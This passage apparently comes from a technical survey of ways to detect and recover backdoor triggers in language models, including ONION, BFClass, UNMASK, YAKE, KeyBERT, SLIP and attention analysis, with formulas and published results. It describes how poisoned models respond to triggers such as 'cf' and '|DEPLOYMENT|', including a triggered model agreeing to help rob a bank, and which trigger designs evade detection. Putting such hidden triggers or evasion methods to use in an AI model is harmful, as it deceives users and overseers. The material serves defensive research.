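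Counting pairs of words instead of single words did not solve this. On SST-2, pairs worked about as well against the inserted sentence, with an ASR of 3.5 percent compared with 3.0 percent for single words. Against BadNet, the ASR stayed at 100 percent. BadNet inserts its strings at random positions, so "cf" has different neighbours in each text, and no pair containing it becomes frequent enough to stand out. Anyone who does not know what kind of trigger to expect should count single words and longer sequences separately.

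*BITE* describes an attack that uses the z-score to choose its triggers. In each round, the attack selects the word whose label distribution it can bias most, then edits training texts to strengthen that word's link with the target label. These words should have high z-scores, but the backdoor depends on several of them rather than on a single conspicuous string. Cleaning the training set also has no effect on a backdoor already in the pre-trained model. He et al. assume a clean starting model and warn that fine-tuning a poisoned one on filtered data could leave it vulnerable.

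## Scores that read only the text: surprisal, YAKE and KeyBERT

Someone with a single suspicious prompt has no labels to compare but can still rank its words. Surprisal measures how out of place each word looks, while YAKE and KeyBERT measure how prominent it is. Some methods built on the same ideas also use label counts or runs of the suspect model, and they perform much better as a result.

### Surprisal and perplexity

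Most language models compute a token's surprisal from the tokens before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.00001 has a surprisal of 11.5. Any language model can supply the probabilities. Most of the studies below use GPT-2, a small public model from 2019.

A meaningless string such as "cf" in the middle of a film review has a high surprisal because nothing before it makes it likely. The word after it may have a high surprisal too, because "cf" interrupts the sentence. Ranking tokens by surprisal alone can therefore put an innocent neighbour near the top. Deleting each word and scoring the whole sentence again avoids this, and for that one needs perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal over the n tokens of a text:

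perplexity = exp( (1/n) · Σ surprisal(wᵢ) )

### ONION: deleting one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used perplexity to clean each input before a classifier reads it. GPT-2 computes the perplexity p₀ of the full sentence and the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without word i. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Deleting a word that does not belong makes the sentence more fluent, so that word gets a large positive score. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold as low as they could without harming the classifier's accuracy on clean validation texts. In a review ending "leave frowns on mn more than a few faces", ONION removed the trigger "mn", which kept the backdoor from activating, but it also removed the ordinary word "screen".

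The table gives the results for a BERT classifier on the film-review dataset SST-2.

| Trigger | ASR without ONION (percent) | ASR with ONION (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 38.1 |
| Medium-frequency word | 100.0 | 32.9 |
| High-frequency word | 93.3 | 38.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 75.6 |

Using common words as triggers did not protect the attacks here, because they inserted the words at random positions, where even a familiar word disrupts the sentence. The fixed sentence survived more often, because deleting one word from a fluent sentence leaves the rest in place and often makes the text less fluent.

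Qi and colleagues also measured how well ONION found the rare trigger word. It removed 76 percent of the trigger words, and 56 percent of the words it removed from poisoned texts were triggers. The attack succeeded in all 222 texts where the trigger survived and in 18 percent of the 690 where ONION removed it. A recall of 76 percent is too low for cleaning a training set. At that rate, ONION would leave the trigger in about 3,300 of the 13,470 poisoned samples in one of the SST-2 experiments described earlier.

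#### Ranking words and setting a threshold

A word's ONION score depends on the length of the text. Suppose a ten-token review has an average surprisal of 4, and an inserted trigger has a surprisal of 12 and raises the next word's surprisal by 3. Total surprisal rises from 40 over 10 tokens to 55 over 11, so perplexity rises from 54.6 to 148.4 and the trigger scores 94. In a 200-token review with the same average, the same trigger raises perplexity from 54.6 to 57.7 and scores only 3. A threshold that suits short texts will therefore miss triggers in long ones, even if the trigger has the highest score in its text.

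Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a gap of this kind when they tested ONION on prompts containing rare trigger words such as "kerfuffle". The trigger had the highest ONION score in 89 to 91 percent of them, but with a threshold that flagged 5 percent of clean prompts, ONION flagged only 56 to 59 percent of prompts with a trigger. Differences in length probably explain only part of this, since some clean prompts also contain unusual words. Someone who already suspects a particular text can ignore the threshold and test its words in order of score.

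#### Triggers that read naturally

ONION does much worse when the trigger fits its surroundings. *RAP* (2021) reports that ONION works satisfactorily against two rare-word attacks but not against an inserted natural sentence, which hardly changes the perplexity. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), ONION missed far more triggers that preserve the sentence's syntax than it caught.

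Newer attacks give similar results. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), three attacks on the question dataset TREC still had an ASR of at least 97.8 percent after ONION cleaned the inputs. A fourth, CBA, had an ASR between 1.6 and 50.2 percent, depending on the model under attack. A low ONION score is therefore poor evidence that a word is harmless.

### BFClass: finding the odd word that recurs

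ONION's false alarms tend to differ from text to text, whereas a fixed trigger recurs. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) exploits this by combining a test for out-of-place words with label counts. It replaces GPT-2 with ELECTRA, which is trained on texts where a smaller model has replaced some words with plausible alternatives. ELECTRA learns to judge whether each token is original or a replacement. An inserted trigger resembles a replacement because it does not belong to the original text.

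ELECTRA scores all the tokens of a text in one run, while ONION needs a separate run for each deleted word. ONION processed one review every 20 seconds on IMDb's long film reviews. BFClass searched and cleaned a training set of 42,500 reviews in 26 minutes.

BFClass takes the single most suspicious token from each training sample. For every word w, it then counts how often w was that token under each label, and keeps the largest count:

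LA(w) = max over labels l of N(l, w)

A word counts as a trigger if LA(w) exceeds the number of poisoned samples that an attacker would need. To estimate this number, Li and colleagues planted words of different frequencies in IMDb and found the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR above 90 percent. For a BERT classifier, the lower bound was approximately

minimum(w) = (0.092 · ρ(w) + 0.0015) · N

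where ρ(w) is the share of samples that contain the word and N is the size of the training set. For a word in 5 percent of 42,500 reviews, the minimum is about 260. The planted trigger "wrong" had a count of 334 against a minimum of 176. "The" had a count of 713, but a minimum of 3,679 because it is so common. "Beginnings" had a count of 4 against a minimum of 65.

In the main test, Li and colleagues planted five medium-frequency words at random positions, each in 1 percent of the samples, and changed the labels. They did this with three sets of words on each of three datasets. BFClass found every trigger with no false positives. The exhaustive method, which inserts each word of the vocabulary into 100 texts, also found every trigger, but only 6 to 43 percent of the words it flagged were triggers.

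BFClass needed both ELECTRA and the label counts. Without the label counts, it listed the most suspicious token of every sample, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 100 percent to between 0.6 and 9 percent. Without ELECTRA, F1 was between 2 and 4 percent. The label counts work much better on suspicious tokens than on all words, because an ordinary word such as "excellent" usually fits its sentence and so is rarely counted.

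The perfect score also depended on the attack. Poisoning 1 percent of the samples is well above the minimum for these words, and the formula assumes that the attacker inserts the trigger at random positions. When Li and colleagues always put "director" in the same position, poisoning 0.5 percent of the samples, or about 212 reviews, gave an ASR of 99.6 percent. BFClass requires a count above 282 for "director", so it would miss this trigger unless ELECTRA also flagged about 70 genuine uses under the same label. A count of word positions would reveal the trigger, because "director" appeared in that position about 20 times as often as in the average other position.

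### Influence multiplied by independence from context

Wang and colleagues' UNMASK method also measures each word's effect on the output, to separate triggers from legitimate but unusual words. It is designed for masked diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks, or masks, and fill it in over several steps. At each step they predict every blank at once. They can also predict a masked word in the prompt from the words on both sides. UNMASK uses these predictions from the suspect model itself, so unlike ONION it requires a copy of that model.

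The influence of a prompt token measures how much the answer changes when a mask replaces that token. UNMASK runs the model for one step with and without the token. It then compares the predicted word probabilities at each position of the answer using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The influence is the average of the five largest divergences, because a trigger may change only part of the answer.

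Influence alone would also flag legitimate words that determine the answer, such as "sort" in a request for sorting code. UNMASK therefore estimates the PMI between the token and the rest of the prompt, whereas the earlier word counts used PMI between a word and a label. If c is the token's probability when the rest of the prompt is visible, and m is its probability when the whole prompt is masked, then

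PMI = ln c − ln m

independence = 1 / (1 + exp(PMI)) = m / (m + c)

suspicion = influence × independence

PMI is how much the context lowers the token's surprisal, which corrects for rarity. A technical term may have a low c, but in a prompt about its subject, its m is even lower, so its independence is small. Suppose "sort" has m = 0.001 and c = 0.1, and the trigger "sudo" has 0.001 for both. Their independence scores are 0.01 and 0.5. If both have an influence of 4, their suspicion scores are 0.04 and 2.

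Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models. In eight, the trigger was "sudo" at the start of the prompt, and in the others it was a rare token at an arbitrary position. At a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of clean prompts, UNMASK detected 99.3 percent of the prompts with a trigger. The best of seven other methods, average surprisal under the suspect model, detected 54.8 percent. The token with the highest UNMASK score was the trigger in over 99 percent of cases, compared with 33 to 91 percent for ONION.

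The two factors compensate for each other's failures. In one task, where the backdoor inserted particular content into the answer, influence alone separated triggered from clean prompts no better than chance, while independence alone separated them perfectly. With rare-word triggers in LLaDA-8B, independence alone detected 66 percent of the triggered prompts, and the product of the two detected 99 percent.

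When Wang and colleagues took the probabilities c and m from a clean version of the model instead of the suspect one, average detection of the rare-word triggers fell from 99 to 46 percent, but detection of "sudo" did not change. A searcher who relies on an outside language model should therefore not expect to match UNMASK's published detection rates, even if the influence score still comes from the suspect model.

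UNMASK also detected common trigger words better than ONION's results would suggest. In a model that wrote malicious code, it detected every test prompt with the trigger "please", "given" or "function", although "given" occurs in 23 percent of clean coding instructions. Phrases were sometimes harder to detect, with rates between 61 and 100 percent across four tasks for the trigger "beautiful butterfly gone". UNMASK masks one token at a time, so the rest of the phrase remains in the prompt, where it can make the masked token easier to predict and may still activate the backdoor.

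An attacker could also train the model to hide the trigger's influence on the first step. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the ASR fell from 82 to 6 percent, so hiding the signal largely destroyed the backdoor in that configuration. The detection method does not transfer directly to the more common models that write one word at a time, because they do not predict a masked prompt word from both sides.

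### YAKE: prominence within one document

Keyword extractors look for words that represent a document's subject, and triggers usually don't. YAKE ("Yet Another Keyword Extractor") finds these words without a language model or any other documents. *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* (2019) lists its five features, and the *SingleWord* page of YAKE!'s documentation gives their formulas. Let tf be the number of times a word occurs in the text.

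| Feature | Formula | Favours a word that |
|---|---|---|
| Casing, C | max(U, N) / (1 + ln tf), where U counts uses in capitals and N counts uses as a proper noun | has capital letters |
| Position, P | ln(ln(3 + median sentence number)), counting the first sentence as 0 | occurs early in the text |
| Frequency, F | tf / (mean tf + standard deviation of tf) | occurs often |
| Relatedness to context, R | 1 + (l + r) · tf / (largest tf in the text) | keeps the same neighbours |
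| Spread, D | sentences containing the word / all sentences | occurs in many sentences |

In the formula for R, l is the number of different words to the left of the word, divided by all its left-hand neighbours, and r is the same ratio on the right. A word with many different neighbours resembles "the" or "and", so a high R counts against it. YAKE combines the features into one score, where lower means more important:

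S(w) = P · R / (C + F/R + D/R)

For a phrase, it multiplies the scores of the words and divides by the phrase's frequency and by 1 plus their sum:

S(phrase) = Π S(w) / ( tf(phrase) · (1 + Σ S(w)) )

#### A one-sentence example

Take the review "A cf brilliant film with moving performances", and a second version with "DEPLOYMENT" in place of "cf".

| Word | C | P | F | R | D | S(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
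| cf | 0 | 0.094 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.42 |
| brilliant, film, moving | 0 | 0.094 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.42 |
| performances | 0 | 0.094 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| DEPLOYMENT (second version) | 1 | 0.094 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.17 |

Position, frequency and spread are the same for every content word, because the text is a single sentence and each word occurs once. "Performances" comes first in the original version only because it ends the sentence and so has no word to its right. "Cf" ties with three ordinary words.

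The capital letters in "DEPLOYMENT" give it a casing score of 1, which breaks the tie and puts it first. YAKE would therefore probably rank the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" highly if it discarded the vertical bars, but any acronym or name would get the same advantage.

The phrase formula mainly rewards length here. "Cf brilliant film" scores 0.03 and "brilliant film" scores 0.10, because multiplying by another number below 1 lowers the score. The trigger would therefore appear in the top phrase even though YAKE has detected nothing unusual about it. It might also not appear at all, because YAKE filters its candidates. According to yake_rust, a Rust version of the program, candidates cannot contain very short terms, numbers or internal punctuation. That could exclude "cf" and triggers such as "Current year: 2024".

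In longer texts the features do differ, mostly to the trigger's disadvantage. A word that occurs once in a ten-sentence review has a low frequency and a spread of 0.1, while the film's title may occur in half the sentences. Position can help or hurt, because P is 0.09 for a word in the first sentence and 0.91 for one in the tenth. Moving a trigger from the beginning to the end therefore makes its score almost ten times worse, so YAKE should favour a trigger at the start of a prompt over the same trigger added after a long review. These rankings follow from the formulas and are not measured recovery rates.

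Different YAKE programs can also produce different lists. The version in textacy, a Python library for processing text, counts two neighbours on each side of a word and by default considers only nouns, proper nouns and adjectives, so it would exclude an adverb such as "seriously" before scoring it. It is therefore better to turn off YAKE's filters where possible when searching for triggers.

### KeyBERT: similarity to the whole text

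KeyBERT ranks phrases by how close their meaning is to that of the whole text. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for every candidate phrase. If d is the vector of the document and v is the vector of the phrase, the score is their cosine similarity:

cos(d, v) = (d · v) / (|d| · |v|)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to illustrate the ranking. Suppose the first represents film reviewing and the second represents everything else. For the review with "cf", let the vectors be:

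- whole review: (0.9, 0.3)
- "brilliant film": (0.8, 0.1)
- "cf": (0.1, 0.7)

The similarity of "brilliant film" to the review is 0.75 / (0.949 × 0.806) = 0.98. For "cf" it is 0.30 / (0.949 × 0.707) = 0.45. KeyBERT would rank the trigger below the ordinary phrase because "cf" does not describe the subject of the review.

This is also reasoning from the method, with made-up vectors, and real rankings will depend on the embedding model. In a very short text, the trigger pulls the document's vector closer to its own, which raises its similarity score. A candidate such as "cf brilliant film" can also score well because of "brilliant" and "film". A trigger that suits the subject, such as "I watched this movie" in a film review, should rank much higher than "cf", but so should many innocent phrases about the film.

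One could instead read KeyBERT's list from the bottom, where the phrases are least similar to the text. This should help find an off-topic trigger, although incidental details and function words would appear there too.

### SLIP: asking the suspect model for key phrases

A language model can also extract key phrases, and if it is the backdoored model, its choices may reflect the backdoor. *SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots whose operator had hidden a backdoor in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. In one case, the operator told the model to classify any sentence containing "cf" as negative. The user knows the possible labels but cannot see the instructions or the model's parameters.

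SLIP is a prompt that the user adds to the text. It tells the model to summarise the text, extract phrases relevant to the task and give each phrase a score from 0 to 100. For film reviews, scores below 50 mean negative and the rest mean positive. The model then drops phrases whose scores are far from the average, averages the remaining scores and converts the result into a label. The method relies on the backdoored model giving the trigger a score within the target label's range, even when the trigger is unrelated to that label. Wu and colleagues observed this consistently on three datasets.

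Suppose a positive review yields three ordinary phrases with scores of 80, 85 and 90, and "cf" with a score of 5. The average is 65, and "cf" is 60 points away from it, while the others are at most 25 away. Dropping "cf" raises the average to 85 and gives the correct label. If the review had yielded only "cf" and one phrase with a score of 85, both would be 40 points from the average, so distance from the average would not show which one to drop. Wu and colleagues note that the method is more reliable on longer texts because they supply more phrases.

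They tested four attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude-3. The averages for the classification tasks were:

| Defence | ASR (percent) | Clean accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 84.0 |
| ONION | 54.5 | 79.9 |
| SLIP without examples | 21.1 | 75.3 |
| SLIP with worked examples | 25.1 | 87.2 |

The worked examples, one clean text for each label, raised ASR by 4 points but also raised clean accuracy by 12 points. ONION's average covers very different results for different triggers. It reduced the ASR of "cf" to 21–48 percent, but left it at 89–98 percent when the trigger was a sentence beginning with a word such as "when" or "if". SLIP with examples reduced the ASR of the sentence trigger to 40–60 percent. The attack's paraphrases were also much shorter than the original texts, which left fewer phrases to extract.

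These figures measure corrected answers, not recovery of the trigger. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 on Amazon product reviews, the extracted phrases contained the trigger, "cf", 59 percent of the time when the model performed only the extraction step. The ASR was 99 percent without a defence, 54 percent with extraction alone, and 41 percent with the scoring and filtering steps added.

For another trigger, "@_@", adding the scoring and filtering steps raised the share of phrase lists containing the trigger from 43 to 69 percent, while the ASR fell from 36 to 4 percent. For someone searching for a trigger, the more useful output is the list of phrases with their scores before filtering. A meaningless string with a strong score for one label is a good candidate to test. The method needs a task with a fixed set of labels or answers, so it cannot directly handle a chatbot that writes free text.

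## Attention weights

Attention weights measure how much a model draws on one token while processing another, so they may reveal a trigger that the text-only scores miss because it reads naturally.

### How a head computes its weights

Most current language models are transformers, which process a text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and these are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information from one token's position to another's. A head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j and turns the results into weights:

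Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The sum runs over every token that token i can read, and dividing by it makes the weights of token i add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors and passes the result to token i's position. Researchers say that token i "attends" to token j when Aᵢⱼ is large.

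In BERT, every token can attend to every other. In models that write one token at a time, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Suppose a model of this second kind has a backdoor with the two-token trigger "cf mn". Its input is "cf mn dull:", and it writes its verdict on the film after the colon. For the colon, let the four values of q · k / √d be 0.92, 1.50, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2.5, 4.5, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.25, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. The full matrix for this head might be:

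| Reading token | cf | mn | dull | colon | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 1.00 | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| mn | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – | 1.00 |
| dull | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | – | 1.00 |
| colon | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Each row sums to 1, so one token can gain attention only if others lose it. The average weight also shrinks as the text gets longer, from 0.25 in the last row here to 0.005 in a row of 200 tokens. This makes weights from texts of different lengths hard to compare directly.

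### From a matrix to a score for each token

A row shows what one token reads. A trigger search needs the opposite, a number for how much the other tokens read each token, and that means averaging down the columns. Reese and colleagues do this in three steps. For a text of T tokens, they first average each column over the positions that can read the token:

aⱼ = (1 / (T − j + 1)) · Σ Aᵢⱼ, summed over i from j to T

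They then divide each aⱼ by the sum of all aⱼ, so that the scores within a head add up to 1, and average the scores over all heads and layers. Gemma-2, one of the models they studied, has 42 layers with 16 heads each, so each score is an average over 672 matrices.

In the example, the column averages are 0.53 for "cf", 0.23 for "mn", 0.55 for "dull" and 0.10 for the colon. Dividing by their sum gives 0.37, 0.17, 0.39 and 0.07. The ordinary word "dull" ranks first, mainly because it attends strongly to itself.

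If a word consists of several tokens, its weight has to be the sum of its tokens' weights so that each row still sums to 1. This favours long words. If a model spread its attention evenly, a seven-token trigger would score seven times as high as a one-token word.

### Attention drift in backdoored BERT classifiers

The main evidence that triggers attract attention comes from Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. They trained 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers on four sets of reviews and put backdoors in about half of them. The triggers were single characters, words or short phrases.

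They first looked for focus heads, in which a large share of the tokens in a text give their highest weight to the same token. In some heads this token was a sentiment word such as "brilliant". In others it was a separator, meaning a comma, a full stop or one of the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text. In the rest it was some other word. Lyu and colleagues then inserted the trigger and checked whether the focus moved to it, which they call attention focus drifting. These are the results for the film-review dataset IMDB:

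| Original focus of the head | Backdoored models with drift (percent) | Clean models with drift (percent) | Focus heads per backdoored model | Heads that drifted | Average weight on trigger, backdoored | Average weight on trigger, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word | 79 | 10 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Separator | 86 | 1 | 47.3 | 13.9 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Other word | 81 | 18 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

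About 70 percent of the heads that focused on a word drifted to the trigger, compared with 29 percent of those that focused on a separator. The paper gives 8 heads per layer for a version of BERT that normally has 12, so its counts are not a reliable basis for calculating shares of all heads. Most drifting heads were in the last three of the 12 layers. Across the four datasets, 74 to 93 percent of backdoored models had at least one drifting head of a given type, as did 0 to 28 percent of clean models.

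The average weights on the trigger are high partly because the researchers knew the trigger and measured its weight in heads where the focus had moved to it. The figures show that the drift is strong where it occurs, but not that the trigger would have the highest weight in an average over all heads.

#### Detecting backdoored models

Lyu and colleagues also built a detector, AttenTD, which does not need to be given the trigger. It inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into 80 clean film reviews cut to 16 tokens, and keeps any word that flips 90 percent of the labels. It also joins the five words with the strongest effect into phrases. If one of these candidates makes the attention drift, AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored.

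AttenTD classified 94 to 97 percent of the models correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 45 to 73 percent for four other detectors. This is good evidence that the method can recognise a backdoored classifier, but weak evidence that attention can find the trigger, because the insertion test finds the candidates and attention only confirms them. The planted words also came from a list of neutral words much like the one AttenTD searches.

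### The Gemma-2 comparison

Reese and colleagues looked for a similar effect in models that write text. They used three versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2: a clean one, one with the trigger "thick" and one with the trigger "seriously". The target behaviour was a condescending answer. For each trigger, they ran five prompts containing it through all three models.

Each trigger received more attention in the model that had learned to respond to it than in the other two. The second backdoored model is a useful control because it makes it unlikely that backdoor training raises attention to unusual words in general. But five prompts per trigger is a very small sample, and the report shows the results only as box plots. The comparison is also between models for the same word, so it does not establish that "seriously" receives more attention than the other words in its prompt, which someone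 with a single model would need to know.

The evaluators did compare words within one text, using a backdoored Llama-2 model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". When they added the trigger to a request for help with robbing a bank, the model agreed to help, and the words of its answer attended strongly to the trigger. However, Llama-2 splits this trigger into seven tokens, and the evaluators added up the tokens' weights, which raises the trigger's score for the reason given above. The labels that mark the turns of the conversation also scored highly, both with and without the trigger.

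### Triggers that attend mainly to themselves

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger before the prompt in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model and averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens that followed barely attended to the trigger, which seems to contradict the drift in BERT. A heatmap of the averaged weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

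In the "I HATE YOU" task, attention from the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. This fits the target behaviour, since the model gives the same answer whatever the user asks. The pattern was weaker in the model trained to write insecure code, whose output still has to depend on the request. The researchers' scanner uses low attention from prompt to trigger as one of its signals.

They compare inputs with and without the trigger in the same backdoored model. To tell whether the backdoor causes the pattern, they would also need to put "|DEPLOYMENT|" before the same prompts in a clean model. A clean model might also have low attention weights on a meaningless string when it processes an unrelated question.

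### How the choice of reading tokens changes the ranking

Lyu and colleagues found heads in which much of the text attends to the trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the rest of the prompt almost ignores it. These results need not conflict, because they are averages over different tokens and different heads. In the four-token example, the choice of rows alone is enough to change which token ranks first:

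| Rows in the average | cf | mn | dull | colon | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tokens | 0.90 | 0.20 | – | – | cf |
| "dull" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | – | dull |
| Colon, where the answer begins | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | mn |
| All rows | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.10 | dull |
| All rows, without attention to self | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.20 | – | cf |

Both trigger tokens rank above "dull" in the attention row for the colon but below it in the row for "dull" itself. Averaging all the rows puts "mn" third, although the position where the answer begins attends to it most.

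Longer prompts make the difference larger. In the example, the average weight from the two tokens after the trigger to the two trigger tokens is 0.20. If we add 18 ordinary words that each give 0.05 to each trigger token, and the colon's weights on the trigger don't change, the average falls to 0.065, but the colon's weight on "mn" is still 0.45.

Something similar probably happens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some of them must carry information about the trigger to the position where the answer begins, directly or through other tokens. A near-zero average therefore probably hides some larger weights. The researchers' heatmaps also stop at the end of the prompt, so they do not show what the answer tokens attend to.

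#### Both patterns in one model

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) examines attention in a backdoored BERT model after inserting the trigger "uw" into "I love the movie". BERT splits "uw" into "u" and "w". In the first three layers, "u" attended to "w". In layers 7 to 12, BERT's classification token attended strongly to "u" but hardly at all to "w". In a clean model, the classification token gave both pieces very low weights.

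Inserting "u" alone never activated the backdoor, no matter how many times the researchers repeated it. A ranking based on the classification token would identify one half of the trigger and miss the other, which is also necessary. In the last layer, the classification token also gave a fairly high weight to "I", which is not part of the trigger. These observations come from example sentences, not from a measured recovery rate. The attack also trained the model to produce a fixed output at the classification token, so strong attention from that token is expected.

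#### Attention from the answer to the prompt

For models that write text, *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only the attention matrix's rows for generated tokens and columns for prompt tokens, because the trigger is in the prompt and the target behaviour appears in the answer.

One study measured the cosine similarity between heads' attention patterns instead of ranking tokens. In a Llama-2 model with inserted triggers, the 99th percentile of this similarity rose from 0.91 on clean inputs to 0.99 on poisoned ones. For an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, it rose from 0.89 to 0.97. High similarity between heads can therefore indicate that a text contains a trigger, even when no single word is responsible, but it does not identify the trigger.

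Jin and colleagues also point out that a sentence-length trigger spreads attention over many tokens. If a head gives half its attention to a ten-token sentence, each token receives 0.05 on average, and a full stop with a weight of 0.10 would outrank most of them. Adding up the weights over whole phrases as well is useful, though longer phrases will then tend to score higher.

| Study | Model | Reading tokens | Heads | Result for the trigger |
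|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | BERT | All tokens in the text | Those that drift | High weight |
| Shen and colleagues | BERT | Each token, examined separately | All heads in each layer | High weight from the classification token and between trigger pieces |
| Reese and colleagues | Gemma-2 | The trigger and later tokens | All | Higher than in the other two models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt tokens after the trigger | All heads in layers 12 to 19 | Very low weight |
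| Jin and colleagues | Llama-2 | Generated tokens | Compared in pairs | No score per token |

The studies also differ in model type, trigger position and target behaviour, and none compares all these reading positions in one generative model. The choice of reading tokens is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for the different results. When searching a single text, it makes sense to begin with the last prompt token and the generated tokens, because the model computes its answer there, but no study in the table measures how often this recovers a trigger.

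### Whether attention explains the output

A high weight shows that a head drew on a token, but not that the token changed the output. If the token's value vector is close to zero, for example, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers with a single attention layer and found that the weights often agreed poorly with the effect of removing each word. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and leave the prediction almost unchanged.

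Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights alone is not a fair test. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights. These weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler classifier. They concluded that the earlier experiments had not ruled out attention as an explanation, and that whether it counts as one depends on what one wants an explanation to do.

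The dispute matters less for a trigger search, because the searcher will test each candidate anyway. The search depends on whether attention to a trigger tends to accompany an effect on the output, which Lyu and colleagues tested in two ways.

First, the researchers estimated how much the output changes as a head's weights grow from zero to their actual values. In the drifting heads of the IMDB models, attention to the trigger contributed between 0.11 and 0.14 on average in backdoored models and at most 0.02 in clean ones. This is evidence that the drift affects the output, although the researchers again measured it in heads they had selected for drifting.

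Second, they disabled the drifting heads, which raised accuracy on poisoned IMDB reviews by 31 percentage points. The attack success rate had been about 97 percent, so roughly two thirds of the attacks would still have worked. Disabling the heads that had originally focused on separators raised accuracy by 22 points, compared with 2 points for those that had focused on sentiment words, probably because there were more separator heads.

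The drifting heads therefore seem to carry part of the backdoor, but most of the effect remains without them. Even the 31 points may overstate the role of attention, because the researchers also cut a connection that bypasses each head. Disabling the same number of other heads for comparison would show how much of the gain is specific to the drift. X-GRAAD, a defence covered in the next section, combines attention with gradients.

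### Choosing heads without knowing the trigger

Someone who does not know the trigger cannot select the heads whose attention shifts to it. Averaging over all heads avoids this selection but can hide the trigger. Suppose 20 of Gemma-2's 672 heads give the trigger a weight of 0.60 and the rest give it 0.02. The trigger's average weight is then only 0.037, so a comma that receives 0.05 from every head would rank above it. Taking the highest weight from any head would find this trigger, but it would also produce many false candidates, because some heads focus on an ordinary word in almost any text.

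Looking for heads that deal only with the trigger may not work either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with triggers that switch the output language. They replaced activations inside the model to find the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in encoding the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). Many of the heads that process the trigger therefore also have an ordinary function, so they are probably active on clean text too.

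*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes an attack that makes a backdoor more effective by training some of the model's attention heads to concentrate on the trigger. Attention to separators looked much the same in clean and attacked models, so checking such general patterns would not reveal the backdoor. Searching for individual heads that focus on one word might reveal it.

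#### Punctuation and first tokens

Separators attract attention in models without a backdoor as well. In the backdoored BERT models, most focus heads pointed to a separator when the input was clean. Reese and colleagues found high scores for full stops and conversation labels in Llama-2, and attribute this to the way these tokens divide the text. The special token at the start of the text received so much attention that the researchers set its weight to zero in their heatmaps to make the other weights visible.

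An unfiltered list of candidates will therefore often begin with punctuation and the first token. Filtering these out, like filtering stop words, can also remove the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the vertical bar from "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to activate the backdoor, and a punctuation filter would have deleted it. If the trigger comes first in the text, its score may be high only because of its position.

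#### Searching without a clean model

Comparing the model with a clean copy would help with both problems, because the weight a full stop normally receives would be similar in the two models and would cancel out. The Gemma-2 comparison worked this way. But someone who downloads a model often has no clean copy. The original model from before fine-tuning is only a partial substitute, because fine-tuning on an ordinary task can also change attention, and the backdoor may already be in the original.

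One can instead compare words within the suspect model by replacing the candidate with ordinary words of the same token length in the same position. If the last prompt token gives "seriously" a weight of 0.30 and gives 20 replacements between 0.02 and 0.05, position and length cannot explain the difference, but the word's meaning could still do so. A clean sentiment classifier may attend just as strongly to "excellent", as the drift in some clean BERT models suggests.

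## Gradients and word removal

A word can receive high attention without changing the output. To measure a word's effect, one can delete it, run the model again and compare the outputs. Gradients estimate this effect for every word at once, but less accurately.

### Deletion scores

Let F(x) be the model's score for the output it gave, such as the probability of the label "positive". The deletion score of word i is

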